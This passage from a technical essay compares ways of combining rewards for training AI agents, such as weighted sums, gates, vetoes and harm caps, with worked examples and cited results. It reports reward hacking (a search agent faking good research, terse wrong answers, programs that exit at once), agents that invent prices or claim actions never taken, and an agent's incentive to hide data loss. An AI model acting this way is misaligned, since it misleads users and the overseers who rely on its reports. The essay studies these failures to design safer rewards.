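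*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) applies the theorem to reinforcement learning, replacing acts with policies and values with the agent's objectives. The weights in the sum must then be the same in every situation and for every policy. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves a similar result that considers only the policies available in a given environment, and uses it to identify aims that no single reward can express. One such aim is to do as well as possible on whichever objective scores lowest, unless the same objective always scores lowest.

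Pitis shows that the objectives also need the same discount factor for the agent to stick to its plans. In his example, an agent can work or play each day. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Playing forever is worth 1.00 and working forever is worth 3.00, but playing today and working from tomorrow is worth 3.20. So the agent plays today, planning to work from tomorrow. But it faces the same choice every day, so it plays forever, which is the worst of the three plans. A developer could create the same problem by discounting immediate credit for precautions more steeply than a harm that appears later, and can avoid it by using one discount factor for both.

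### Keeping the price during training

Even a well-chosen penalty may have little effect on the trained agent. GRPO divides each run's advantage by the spread of scores in its group. He and colleagues show that when a group contains only two different scores, and a fraction $\rho$ of its runs get the higher one, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{high}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}, \qquad A_{\text{low}} = -\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

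When one run in a group of eight scores below the other seven, and those seven tie, its advantage is about −2.6 however large the gap. The run that lost the data therefore had the same advantage under the plain sum and the voiding rule, and a penalty of 1,000 would not change it. If no run loses the data but one skips the dry run, that run scores 2 while the others score 3, and its advantage is also about −2.6. Within their groups, the update discourages skipping the dry run as strongly as losing the data.

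This helps to explain an earlier failure. Other researchers had tried to train one model to follow whatever accuracy target the user put in the prompt. They set the penalty for a wrong answer at $t/(1-t)$ for a target $t$, but the model behaved almost identically at every target. He and colleagues reproduced the failure and found that few groups contained all three scores. The size of the penalty affects the advantages only in groups that do. After they stopped dividing by the spread and made the rewards more stable, their 4-billion-parameter model learned to respond to the penalty. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions it declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

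Without the division, a few groups with very large penalties can dominate the updates and make training unstable. He et al. multiply all the rewards for a given target by $(1-t)^b$, and raise $b$ from 0 to 1 during training. This shrinks the largest penalties, and it shrinks the credit by the same factor, so the break-even point doesn't change.

### Norms and praise in the civility game

Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, apply the sum to moral conduct. They distinguish acts that morality requires from acts that are good but go beyond duty. They define a moral value as a set of norms and a function that rates actions from −1 to 1. The normative reward $R_N$ is −1 each time the agent breaks a norm, and the evaluative reward $R_E$ gives credit for praiseworthy acts. They regard the two as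 equally important, so the ethical reward is $R_N + R_E$. The penalty is for a forbidden act rather than its result, though in their example the forbidden act hurts someone.

In the public civility game, two agents are on their way to work when the learner finds rubbish blocking its path. It can throw the rubbish aside, which hurts the other agent if that agent is in the way, or take it to a bin, which is slower. The other agent follows a fixed routine, except that it has a 50% chance of standing still at the start. The learner earns 20 points of individual reward for reaching its destination and loses 1 point for each step elsewhere. Its ethical reward is −1 for hitting the other agent with the rubbish and +1 for using the bin.

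Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call a policy ethical if it never breaks a norm and earns as much evaluative reward as any policy can. Condition 1 is that at least one such policy exists. By Theorem 1, every policy that maximises $R_N + R_E$ is then ethical. No policy can have a normative total above 0 or an evaluative total above the maximum, $M$, so the sum can't exceed $M$. Condition 1 guarantees that some policy reaches $M$. Every optimal policy must therefore reach it too, which requires a normative total of 0 and an evaluative total of $M$.

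The agent also has its own goal, so the designers need to decide how much the ethical reward should count relative to that goal. They give the individual reward a weight of 1 and look for the smallest ethical weight $w_e$ that makes the ethical policy the only optimal one. To do this, they first compute the convex hull, the set of policies that are optimal for at least one choice of positive weights. In the civility game, the hull contains three policies.

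| Policy | Individual value | Ethical value | Range of $w_e$ where it is optimal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unethical: throws the rubbish aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.5 | 0 to 5.2 |
| Regimented: never hits the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Ethical: takes the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | 7 and above |

They then compare the ethical policy with the policy that has the next-highest ethical value. The ethical policy wins if

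$$0.59 + 0.24\,w_e > 1.43 + 0.12\,w_e$$

which gives $w_e > 0.84/0.12 = 7$. In other words, always using the bin costs the agent 0.84 of individual value and gains 0.12 of ethical value, so each unit of ethical value must be worth more than 7 units of individual value. At a weight of 6, the agent would obey the norm but earn only half the available praise. With a weight of 7.1, an agent using Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each situation, learned the ethical policy. The designers here derive the weight from the environment instead of guessing it, which answers part of the complaint that the price is arbitrary.

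### When no policy is best on both counts

Theorem 1 depends on Condition 1, which fails in some simple cases. Suppose the learner can either put the rubbish in the bin and earn +1, or throw it at the other agent and get past in time to bin three more pieces further on. Ignoring discounting, the second policy scores −1 + 3 = +2, so maximising the sum produces an agent that throws rubbish at the other agent. Only a policy that breaks the norm can earn the maximum credit of 3, so no policy achieves both the highest credit and the lowest penalty.

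Raising $w_e$ can't help, because the weight multiplies both the penalty and the credit. The policy that throws the rubbish gets $2w_e$ and the clean policy gets $w_e$, so a higher weight only widens the gap. It can even cause the violation. Suppose the clean policy also earns 5 more points of individual reward. The agent will then choose it as long as $5 + w_e > 2w_e$, or $w_e < 5$. If a developer raises the weight above 5 to make the agent more ethical, the agent will switch to throwing the rubbish.

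Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues defend Condition 1 with the principle that "ought implies can", meaning that an agent can learn to behave ethically only if it is able to. But the agent in this case can obey the norm. It just earns less praise than the policy that breaks it. Condition 1 therefore requires more than the principle supports, and it may well fail wherever a forbidden shortcut leaves time for more praiseworthy work.

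A separate weight on the penalty solves the problem. If a violation subtracts $w_N$ instead of 1, the policies score $3 - w_N$ and 1, so the one without a violation scores higher once $w_N$ is above 2. More generally, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* that in any finite environment, and for any strict ranking of objectives, some set of positive weights makes the policies that respect the ranking optimal. For two objectives, the weight on the more important one has to exceed the most that any other policy gains on the lesser objective per unit lost on the more important one. In the example above, that is two extra points of credit for one violation.

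The necessary weight can be very large when the harm is uncertain. If a riskier routine earns 2 more points of credit and adds only 1 percentage point to the chance of harm, the penalty must exceed 2/0.01 = 200 to outweigh the extra credit. At that level, the careful database migration, with a credit of 3 and a 2% risk, averages less than −1, so an agent free to decline the job would do so. Smaller weights are sometimes enough. In a simulated driving task that already deducted 10 points for hitting a pedestrian or crossing a bumpy area, weights of 0.55 on safety and 0.75 on comfort made the car avoid both entirely, though its individual value fell from 10 to 6.

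Finding such weights also takes a lot of computation. The 2023 method handled simulated environments with seven objectives and almost a million states in under five hours. Nearly all of that time went to computing the convex hull, and the computation required grew exponentially with the number of objectives. A language-model agent that writes free text can reach vastly more states, so its developers have to choose the weights by judgement and trial and error.

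### A search agent trained on a sum

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's book subtitled "What Broke & Why", describes what happened with one such choice. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching for information. With a reward for correct answers alone, it often answered from memory or ignored what it had found. Verma therefore switched to a reward with five terms, one for correctness and four for how the agent worked:

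- Correctness, or F1, scores the overlap between the agent's answer and the right one, from 0 to 1.
- Grounding gives credit when the retrieved passages support the answer.
- Cost deducts points for tool calls.
- Redundancy deducts points for repeating similar searches.
- Action validity deducts points for malformed tool calls.

The reward was a weighted sum of all five terms. It contained no penalty for harm, and a wrong answer only reduced or eliminated the credit for correctness. Each term was scored independently, so the agent could earn credit for grounding and avoid the deductions even if its answer was wrong.

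The agent improved early in training, and at step 500 it gave exactly the right answer to 26.8% of test questions on average. By step 1,000 its training reward was about 0.50, but its accuracy on the test questions had fallen to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected that the agent's outputs were hitting the length limit and doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416. Verma concluded that the agent had learned to look like a good researcher without finding the right answers.

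The account is less clear about what that looked like. Verma writes that the agent learned to search a lot, but the record for step 1,000 shows about one query per question and a grounding score of about 88%. Those figures are consistent with an agent that searched as little as possible and stayed close to what it found, which is the behavior the cost and grounding terms rewarded.

To remedy this, Verma multiplied the four process terms by a factor that is 0 when F1 is 0 and rises with F1, so that they count only to the extent that the answer is right. In later comparisons, a version without this factor avoided collapse but performed worse than the version with it. A version rewarded only for F1 collapsed after making far too many searches. The process terms were therefore useful, and the problem was how Verma had combined them. These comparisons come from one project with a small model,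 and Verma calculates that establishing a difference of 5 percentage points takes about 16 runs of each version.

Verma also argues that new weights would only have moved the problem elsewhere. This is too strong as a claim about which policy is best, because the 2023 theorem implies that a large enough weight on correctness would give it priority in any finite environment. It is more plausible as a claim about training, where updates follow whichever term is easiest to improve at the time. An agent can often cut its searches or stick to its sources more easily than it can find the right answer. A term that varies widely between runs can also dominate the sum even when its weight is small. Verma therefore advises developers to log each term separately and to measure accuracy on questions outside the training set, since the total reward in this run did not reveal the fall in accuracy.

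## Making credit conditional on an acceptable outcome

Verma repaired the search agent's reward by making the process terms depend on the right answer. A rule that counts one reward only if a condition on another is met is a gate. For process credit $C$ and harm $H$, a gated reward is

$$R = w_C\,g\,C - w_H\,H$$

where $g$ is 1 if the outcome is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. The voiding rule in the database example has this form.

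The case for a gate is clearest when credit is plentiful. Suppose the agent finds nine more small checks that each earn a point, so a careful run collects 12 points instead of 3. Under the plain sum, a careful run that loses the data now scores 12 − 10 = 2, which is better than a careless run that keeps it. Under the gate, it scores −10 however many checks it included. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) points out that in a sum, many slightly good scores can hide one that is critically low, and that the sum keeps rewarding improvement in scores that are already good enough. For this reason, some designers of ethical agents multiplied scores instead of adding them. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) includes a reward that multiplies an agent's comfort by a score for avoiding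 over-consumption, so a high value of one can't make up for a very low value of the other.

This protection applies only within a single run. Across runs, the agent still weighs expected credit against the risk, so the voiding rule's break-even risk is 23% rather than zero.

### Multiplying the outcome by the process

The simplest gate is a product. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *HaPRL*, use one to train visual search agents, which answer questions about large images by choosing regions to zoom in on. An agent rewarded only for correct answers gets as much for guessing as for finding a sign and reading it. To judge the search itself, the researchers recorded how people looked for the answers to 1,104 such questions, including their mouse movements and zooms, and condensed each recording into a list of the regions inspected and the evidence found. A language model compares each of the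 agent's runs with the human search of the same image. It scores five aspects of the run, such as whether the agent gathered enough evidence and whether each step made progress, and a weighted average of these gives a process score between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$R = r_{\text{out}} \times r_{\text{proc}}$$

where $r_{\text{out}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer earns nothing, and correct answers rank by the quality of the search.

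A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 44.3% accuracy over six benchmarks, compared with 34.0% for the same model trained on correctness alone. On the hardest benchmark, training on correctness raised accuracy from 6.6% to 8.5%, but the average process score of the correct answers, which reflects how well the model searched, fell from 71.5 to 65.6 out of 100. Training on the product raised accuracy to 20.8% and the process score to 75.3.

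These experiments compare the product with an outcome reward, not with a sum of the same two scores, so they show the value of process credit more clearly than the value of the gate. They also show that a gate on the outcome can't prevent the damage from ranking correct answers badly. When Chen and colleagues paired each image with the human search of a different image, average accuracy dropped to 28.6%, lower than with training on correctness alone, even though wrong answers still earned nothing.

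A pure product also contains no penalty. If the database agent earned 3 points for a careful run that kept the data and 0 for every other run, going ahead at a 90% risk of loss would average 0.3 points, more than the 0 for declining. Zero is a reasonable score when a wrong answer is little worse than none, as with a question about a picture, but not when the agent deletes the customer records. When the bad outcome is a harm, the reward needs the separate penalty $w_H H$ in addition to the gate.

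Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, gate only part of the reward. They train models to reason about images and score the steps by comparing intermediate results with those of a reference solution. Simple matching rules do the comparison, and a model can't gain by repeating a step, because each reference result counts once and the score is an average over all the steps written. The total reward is

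$$R = 0.10\,R_{\text{fmt}} + 0.25\,R_{\text{right}} + 0.75\,R_{\text{right}}\,R_{\text{rule}}\,(1 + 0.15\,R_{\text{cons}})$$

Here $R_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 if the response has the required format, $R_{\text{right}}$ is 1 if the final answer is correct, $R_{\text{rule}}$ is the share of steps that match, and $R_{\text{cons}}$ is 1 if the last step agrees with the final answer. A well-formatted wrong answer scores 0.10 even if every step before the last was right. A well-formatted correct answer scores 0.35 with no matching steps and about 1.21 with a full match. So a correct answer reached through unexpected steps keeps some reward, whereas the *HaPRL* product could reduce that reward to nearly zero. This matters because a valid solution may compute quantities that the reference solution doesn't contain.

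The format credit stays outside the gate. It is small, but dividing by the spread can magnify it, just as it magnified the point for the dry run. When all the responses to a question are wrong and only some are well formatted, the update trains the model on format as strongly as it would train it on correctness in a group with the same split. This may be harmless for a format that the model soon masters, but if credit for precautions were left outside a gate, it would affect training just as strongly.

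Over twelve comparisons with the original models, the full *StructReward* training raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points. The training also included exercises in judging and correcting solutions, and no version removed only the gate, so the gate's contribution is unknown.

### Scaling the reward instead of switching it off

A gate can also close gradually. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, apply this idea to the tendency of trained models to write longer and longer responses. Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling, multiplies the task reward $R$ by a factor that shrinks with length:

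$$\hat{R} = R \times \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the response, $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length in its group, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha = 1$, a response of average length keeps half its reward and one twice as long keeps a third. Because the comparison is with other responses to the same problem, a hard problem that needs a long solution doesn't count against the model.

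The usual alternative adds a bonus for brevity, $R + \lambda S$, where $S$ is higher for shorter responses. Li, Lou and colleagues say this has a compensatory effect, meaning that the model can raise its total reward by writing less, whether or not it solves the problem. They explain the effect by subtracting the group average from each kind of reward. A response's deviation from the average $S$ then has the fixed weight $\lambda$ in the sum but the weight $R$ in the product $R \times S$, so the product rewards brevity only in successful responses.

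The two methods differ most when every response in a group fails. The product gives them all 0, so the group has no effect on training, while the sum still gives the highest reward to the shortest failure, however small $\lambda$ is. In experiments, the sum lowered the task reward at every $\lambda$ tested. Training with the product gave a score of 44.0 on problems from a 2024 mathematics contest, with an average of 8,760 tokens, while GRPO without length control scored 41.0 with 12,885.

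The same device could soften the gate on process credit. Suppose credit shrinks and the penalty grows in proportion to the share of records lost. A careful run that loses a tenth of the records keeps 2.7 points of credit and receives a penalty of 1, for a total of 1.7. This avoids a sudden jump when a small loss becomes unacceptable. But any careful run that loses less than about 23% of the records scores above zero, so credit can again make up for harm. A developer who wants a strict guarantee against this has to accept a jump in the reward somewhere.

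### A veto that only takes reward away

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, gate a reward in one direction only. They train image generators on a score that predicts which images people will prefer. Their model learned to exploit this score in two ways. It put garbled writing into pictures that called for none, and it drifted towards photographic realism when the user had asked for a drawing. The researchers built detectors for both faults, and combined them with the preference score $z$ by

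$$\bar{z} = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

where $v$ is 1 if any relevant detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. Since $z$ is measured relative to the average image in the batch, it can be negative. A faulty image with a preference score of 2 drops to 0, while one with a score of −1 stays at −1. An image without a fault keeps the score it had, with no bonus for being clean.

Ban and colleagues compared the veto with adding the detectors' verdicts as another term in the sum. They measured how often a judging model chose the new images over the original generator's.

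| Use of the fault detectors | Win rate, first preference model | Win rate, second preference model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Added to the sum | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| One-sided veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |

The veto did far better than the sum, but no better overall than leaving the detectors out. It did change why images won, with clean text accounting for 9% of the wins, compared with 3% without detectors. Each figure comes from one training run, so the small differences may be noise. The large gap between the veto and the sum is less likely to be noise, because it appeared with both preference models and under a second judging model.

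Ban and colleagues' explanation of the gap is incomplete. They say that a sum rewards the model for satisfying the detectors, which gives it one more target to exploit. But their training subtracts the group average, so a bonus for every clean image has the same effect as an equal penalty for every faulty one. The sum and the veto differ in when the detectors matter. In the sum, avoiding a fault adds the same fixed amount to the reward of a good image as to that of a bad one, so a dull, clean picture can beat an attractive faulty one by a margin limited only by the detectors' weight. Under the veto, a fault removes only the advantage that the image's preference score would have given it.

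For the database agent, a veto of this kind would cancel credit after a loss but would not reward a run merely because nothing went wrong. An agent could earn a reward for avoiding loss by declining every job, so leaving that reward out removes one source of the inaction trap.

### Why a sum can drift towards the easier reward

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed argument for gating. In one example, a model must find the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21. A model trained only on correctness works through the problem in 205 tokens and correctly answers 4. A model trained with an added reward for responses under 200 tokens writes eight tokens and answers 1. Correctness and brevity are both worth rewarding, but the second model reliably earns the brevity reward by giving up on correctness.

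Their theory models a primary reward $R_P$ and an auxiliary reward $R_A$, each either 0 or 1. The policy chooses among three actions: an idle one, one that favours the auxiliary reward and one that favours the primary reward. The task has a compatibility $\eta$, the chance that an action earns both rewards, and a success rate $\rho$, the chance that the primary-favouring action earns the primary reward when it doesn't earn both.

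| Action | Both rewards | Auxiliary only | Primary only | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Auxiliary-favouring | $\eta$ | $1-\eta$ | 0 | 0 |
| Primary-favouring | $\eta$ | 0 | $(1-\eta)\rho$ | $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$ |

The action that favours the auxiliary reward always earns it, just as anyone can write a short answer, but the action that favours the primary reward sometimes fails, as honest attempts at a problem do.

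A rule $f$ for combining the rewards is symmetric if swapping the two rewards never changes the result. The equal-weight sum is one example. If $f$ also pays more for one reward than for none, and never less for both than for one, the auxiliary-favouring action has the higher average by

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big(f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big)$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, $\rho = 0.9$ and the plain sum, the auxiliary-favouring action has an average reward of 1.10 and the other action 1.01, even though the auxiliary-favouring action earns the primary reward only 10% of the time and the other action earns it 91% of the time.

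By Theorem 1, GRPO training then brings the probability of the auxiliary-favouring action close to 1, wherever training starts, as long as $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1. The theorem covers average updates and leaves out sampling noise. The proof uses the fact that a run's advantage never falls when its own reward rises and the other runs stay the same. The auxiliary-favouring and primary-favouring actions earn the joint reward equally often. In the remaining cases, the auxiliary-favouring action always earns a single reward and the primary-favouring action does not always earn one, so the auxiliary-favouring action has a higher average advantage at every point in training. Since advantages average to zero over the policy, the idle action keeps becoming less likely relative to the auxiliary-favouring action. Once the idle action has almost disappeared, only two actions are left, and the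 probability of the auxiliary-favouring action approaches 1 because its average advantage is higher.

The takeover may not be visible early in training. If the policy starts with 50% of its choices idle, 45% primary-favouring and 5% auxiliary-favouring, the primary-favouring action first becomes more common, because it also earns more reward than doing nothing, and only later gives way to the auxiliary-favouring action. Verma's search agent also improved before it got worse. The drift can also be extremely slow. With $\eta = 0.8$ and $\rho = 0.5$, it took about a million updates from one starting point.

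Whether the drift is a failure depends on what the developer wants. If the true value of a response is $w_P R_P + w_A R_A$, the primary-favouring action is better only when $\rho\,w_P > w_A$. A developer who cares almost as much about brevity as about correctness should be content with short wrong answers on problems the model rarely solves.

The same inequality suggests keeping the sum but giving the primary reward enough weight. At a success rate of 5%, the primary reward would need more than 20 times the weight of the auxiliary reward. But dividing by the spread can cancel this weight, just as it can cancel the size of a penalty. The weight also has an effect only in groups that contain a correct answer, and there are few such groups for the problems where it is most needed.

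Li, Woo and colleagues therefore propose Trust-Anchored Gating, or TAG. It selects one reward as the anchor and counts the others only when the anchor is satisfied. With the primary reward as the anchor and one auxiliary reward, the formula is

$$f_{\text{TAG}} = R_P\,\frac{1 + \lambda R_A}{1 + \lambda}$$

At $\lambda = 1$, a wrong answer scores 0 at any length, a long correct answer scores 0.5 and a short correct answer scores 1. In the example with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the primary-favouring action now averages 0.505 and the auxiliary-favouring one 0.10. Theorem 2 reverses the result of Theorem 1. For any positive $\lambda$, training converges to the primary-favouring action from any starting policy if $\rho$ is above 0 and $\eta$ is below 1.

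To choose the anchor, the method trains a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps, measures how much each copy's writing differs from the original model's, and picks the reward that caused the least change. The reasoning is that an easily exploited reward quickly pulls a model into strange behaviour, such as giving the same bare answer to everything. This procedure picked correctness in every setting tested. Li, Woo and colleagues acknowledge that a small change doesn't guarantee the reward matches what the developer wants. A developer who already knows that avoiding harm comes first doesn't need the procedure.

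They tested the gate mainly on two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The table gives Qwen3-4B's pass@4 on mathematics problems, which is the share of problems it solves at least once in four attempts. The auxiliary reward went to short responses in one setting and to any negative final answer in the other. Only about 5% of the correct answers were negative, so the second reward imitates a flaw in an automatic grader.

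| Training reward | pass@4 with brevity reward | Average length in tokens | pass@4 with negative-answer reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 |
| Equal-weight sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 |
| Lower of the two rewards | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 |
| TAG | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 |

With the brevity reward, TAG scored about 5 percentage points lower than training on correctness alone and cut the length by 44%. The sum scored about 41 points lower. Reducing the auxiliary weight to 0.1 avoided the negative-answer flaw in the 4-billion-parameter model but not in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, whose pass@4 ended at 0.040, so a weight that is safe for one model can be unsafe for another. Programming tasks showed a similar pattern. When an auxiliary reward went to programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, the larger model trained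 on the sum learned to write programs that exit at once and solve nothing. Its pass@4 fell to 0.108, compared with 0.585 with TAG.

The row for the lower of the two rewards describes a gate. When each reward is 0 or 1, the lower of the two equals their product, so the rule gives a reward only to responses that earn both. In the theoretical model, both serious actions then average exactly $\eta$, so the rule doesn't favour the primary one. A correct but long solution earns as little as a wrong one, and a bare guess that happens to be right earns the full reward. TAG avoids these problems because a correct answer keeps half its reward without the auxiliary part, and *StructReward* has the same feature. The product in *HaPRL* avoids them because a graded process score is rarely zero. A gate on process credit should therefore leave a good outcome with some reward of its own.

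In these experiments the primary reward is always correctness and the auxiliary one is brevity, speed or a grading flaw. None of them rewarded precautions or caused harm, so applying the result to precautions and data loss is an inference. The parallel is plausible where credit is easier to earn than a good result. For example, an agent can run a backup command every time without checking that the backup works. But the theorem doesn't cover the database example as it stands, because a sum with 3 points of credit and a penalty of 10 isn't symmetric. Harm is also usually rare. Most careless migrations lose no data, which corresponds to a high $\eta$, and the theorem's advantage for the easier reward shrinks in proportion to $1-\eta$, so the drift would be weaker and slower than with brevity.

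### Counting success only if the agent followed the procedure

Making process credit conditional on the outcome doesn't affect a careless agent that happens to keep the data, because that agent has no process credit to lose. It still collects any reward for finishing the job. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reverses the condition and counts success only if the agent followed the procedure. It uses this rule to evaluate agents, not to train them.

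Their tests come from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle requests from simulated customers of an airline and a shop. The benchmark records a success if the task ends in the right state, for example with the correct booking in the database. Cao and colleagues multiply that result $U$ by six further marks, each 0 or 1:

$$U' = U \cdot I_{pc} \cdot I_{pf} \cdot I_{ec} \cdot I_{df} \cdot I_{intent} \cdot I_{qf}$$

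The marks record whether the agent obeyed company policy, described that policy accurately, did what it claimed to have done, reported data faithfully, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. A corrupt success is a run that reaches the right state but fails at least one of these checks.

| Model and domain | Success rate | Success rate after the gate | Share of successes disqualified |
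| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, shop | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% |

Newer models have replaced all three, but the size of the effect still matters for any reward based on results alone. In the shop, Mistral's model beat Kimi on plain success but scored lower than Kimi once the gate was applied. Among other faults, it invented prices and confirmation numbers. GPT-5 sometimes promised a customer an action and never carried it out.

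GPT-5 also judged the runs, including its own. When the researchers checked all 131 airline successes that the judge had disqualified, they confirmed about 94% to 95% of the disqualifications for each model. Some of the others depended on wording, as when an agent called a fare "forfeited" instead of "non-refundable". This check doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed.

Used as a reward, the reverse gate would make declining the job better than doing it carelessly in the database example. Suppose that finishing the migration with the data intact earns 5 points, on top of the penalty of 10 for a loss. If only process credit is gated, careless runs average 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, which is better than declining. With the reverse gate, the 5 points require all three precautions, so careless runs average −2 and declining is better. Careful runs still average 0.98 × 5 − 0.02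 × 10 = 4.7, even without separate credit for the precautions.

This approach depends on the checklist being right. An agent fails the gate if it uses a safer method than the one listed, or if it breaks a trivial rule. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their gate treats every violation as equally serious, and suggest weighting violations by risk. In training, an all-or-nothing product of seven marks would also leave many groups of runs with only zeros, as any strict gate does.

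### Negative scores and repeated violations

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis on agents that learn to follow norms, raises two arithmetical objections to gates that multiply a reward by zero. First, multiplying a negative reward by zero increases it. If an agent has collected −4 from delays and wasted steps, a violation that sets its score to 0 raises its score by 4 points. Second, two violations are penalized no more than one, because zero times zero is still zero, so after the first violation the agent has no reason to avoid another.

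Penalizing violations by multiplying the reward by a factor between 0 and 1 fails when the reward is negative. If each violation halves the score, −4 becomes −2 and then −1, so every violation improves the score. Alcaraz also objects to an ordinary penalty, because an agent that can earn unlimited reward may gain more from a violation than it loses to the penalty. The thesis instead estimates violations separately from reward.

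Group Relative Reward Rescaling would have the same problem with negative rewards. With $\alpha = 1$, a response with a task reward of −1 would score −0.5 at average length and −0.33 at twice that length, so the method would favor longer bad responses. Li, Lou and colleagues rule this out in their analysis by assuming rewards between 0 and 1.

*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) deals with repeated violations by combining a gate with a charge. If a run earns an ordinary return $R$ and commits $v$ violations, its value is

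$$\sigma\big(12\,(\tau - v)\big)\,R - \rho_u\,v$$

The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at zero, so the gate is open while $v$ is below the tolerance $\tau$ and shut once $v$ is above it. In the strict version, $\tau$ is 0.5 and the penalty $\rho_u$ is 10 per violation. A run with a return of 20 then gets a reward of about 20 with no violations, −10 with one and −20 with two. A more lenient version tolerates one, two or four violations, with a penalty of 1 per violation. In one test environment, each violation added about 2.5 points of return, so an agent gained by committing as many violations as were tolerated.

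The charge doesn't fully solve the problem with negative scores, because the gate multiplies the whole return even when it is negative. In the strict version, a run with a return of −20 and no violations is worth about −20, but one violation shuts the gate and raises the value to about −10. Breaking a rule therefore raises the value of any run whose return is below about −10. The flaw makes no difference in an environment where returns never fall that low.

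| Rule | Can a violation raise a negative score? | Does a second violation cost more? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiply the whole score by 0 | Yes | No |
| Halve the whole score for each violation | Yes | Only if the score is positive |
| *HaPRL*, TAG, gated success in *Beyond Task Completion* | No, because no score is negative | No |
| One-sided veto | No | No |
| Smooth gate on the return, plus a charge of 10 | Yes, below about −10 | Yes |
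| Gate on process credit, plus a penalty that grows with harm | No, if the credit is never negative | Yes |

The one-sided veto escapes the problem of negative scores because it touches only positive ones. It doesn't distinguish one fault from two, since $v$ is 1 in both cases. Joining the veto to a charge meets both objections. If $S$ is everything the agent has earned apart from the penalty for harm, and $g$ is again 1 or 0, the rule is

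$$R = g\,\max(S, 0) + \min(S, 0) - w_H\,H$$

A run with $S = -4$ that then causes a harm with a penalty of 10 scores −14, and a second such harm lowers the score to −24. The voiding rule in the database example is a special case, because credit for precautions is never negative there. However, the flat 10-point penalty for any loss would have to become one that grows with the number of records lost.

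Even under this version, no further precaution earns credit once the data is lost. The growing penalty still gives the agent a reason to stop before it deletes more, but no reason to tell the owner. If the reward drops only when someone notices the loss, the gate also gives the agent more reason to hide it. Hiding the loss would save a careful agent 10 points under the plain sum and 13 under the gate, where it would also keep its 3 points of credit.

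## Keeping the two scores apart and giving harm priority

A gate changes when credit counts, but the reward is still one number, and an agent that maximises it will still accept some risk of harm to earn credit. The alternative is to score harm and credit separately and never add them together. Supporters of this approach regard them as different quantities, because harm happens to the owner of the database, while credit describes how the agent worked. A careful run that loses the data is then recorded as one loss and 3 points of credit, and neither figure changes the other. The agent compares its options on harm first and considers credit only if harm doesn't settle the choice.

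If the two scores are kept apart and harm takes priority, nobody has to decide how many precautions are worth one lost database. The credit also stays available for other decisions, such as which of two agents to use again, whereas the voiding rule erases it. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) separates an agent's mission from its normative constraints because a single reward that has to balance obligations, permissions and prohibitions is easy to get wrong.

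### A cap on expected harm

A constrained decision process is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a second signal for harm and a limit on that signal. If $C$ is the credit from a run, $H$ is the harm and $d$ is the cap, the task is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[C] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[H] \le d$$

A common way to solve it uses a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which works as an adjustable penalty. Training alternates between two steps. The agent improves its policy on the reward $C - \lambda H$, and then the training program compares the average harm $\bar{H}$ in recent runs with the cap and sets

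$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta(\bar{H} - d)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The penalty rises while the agent exceeds the cap and falls, though never below zero, while the agent stays under it.

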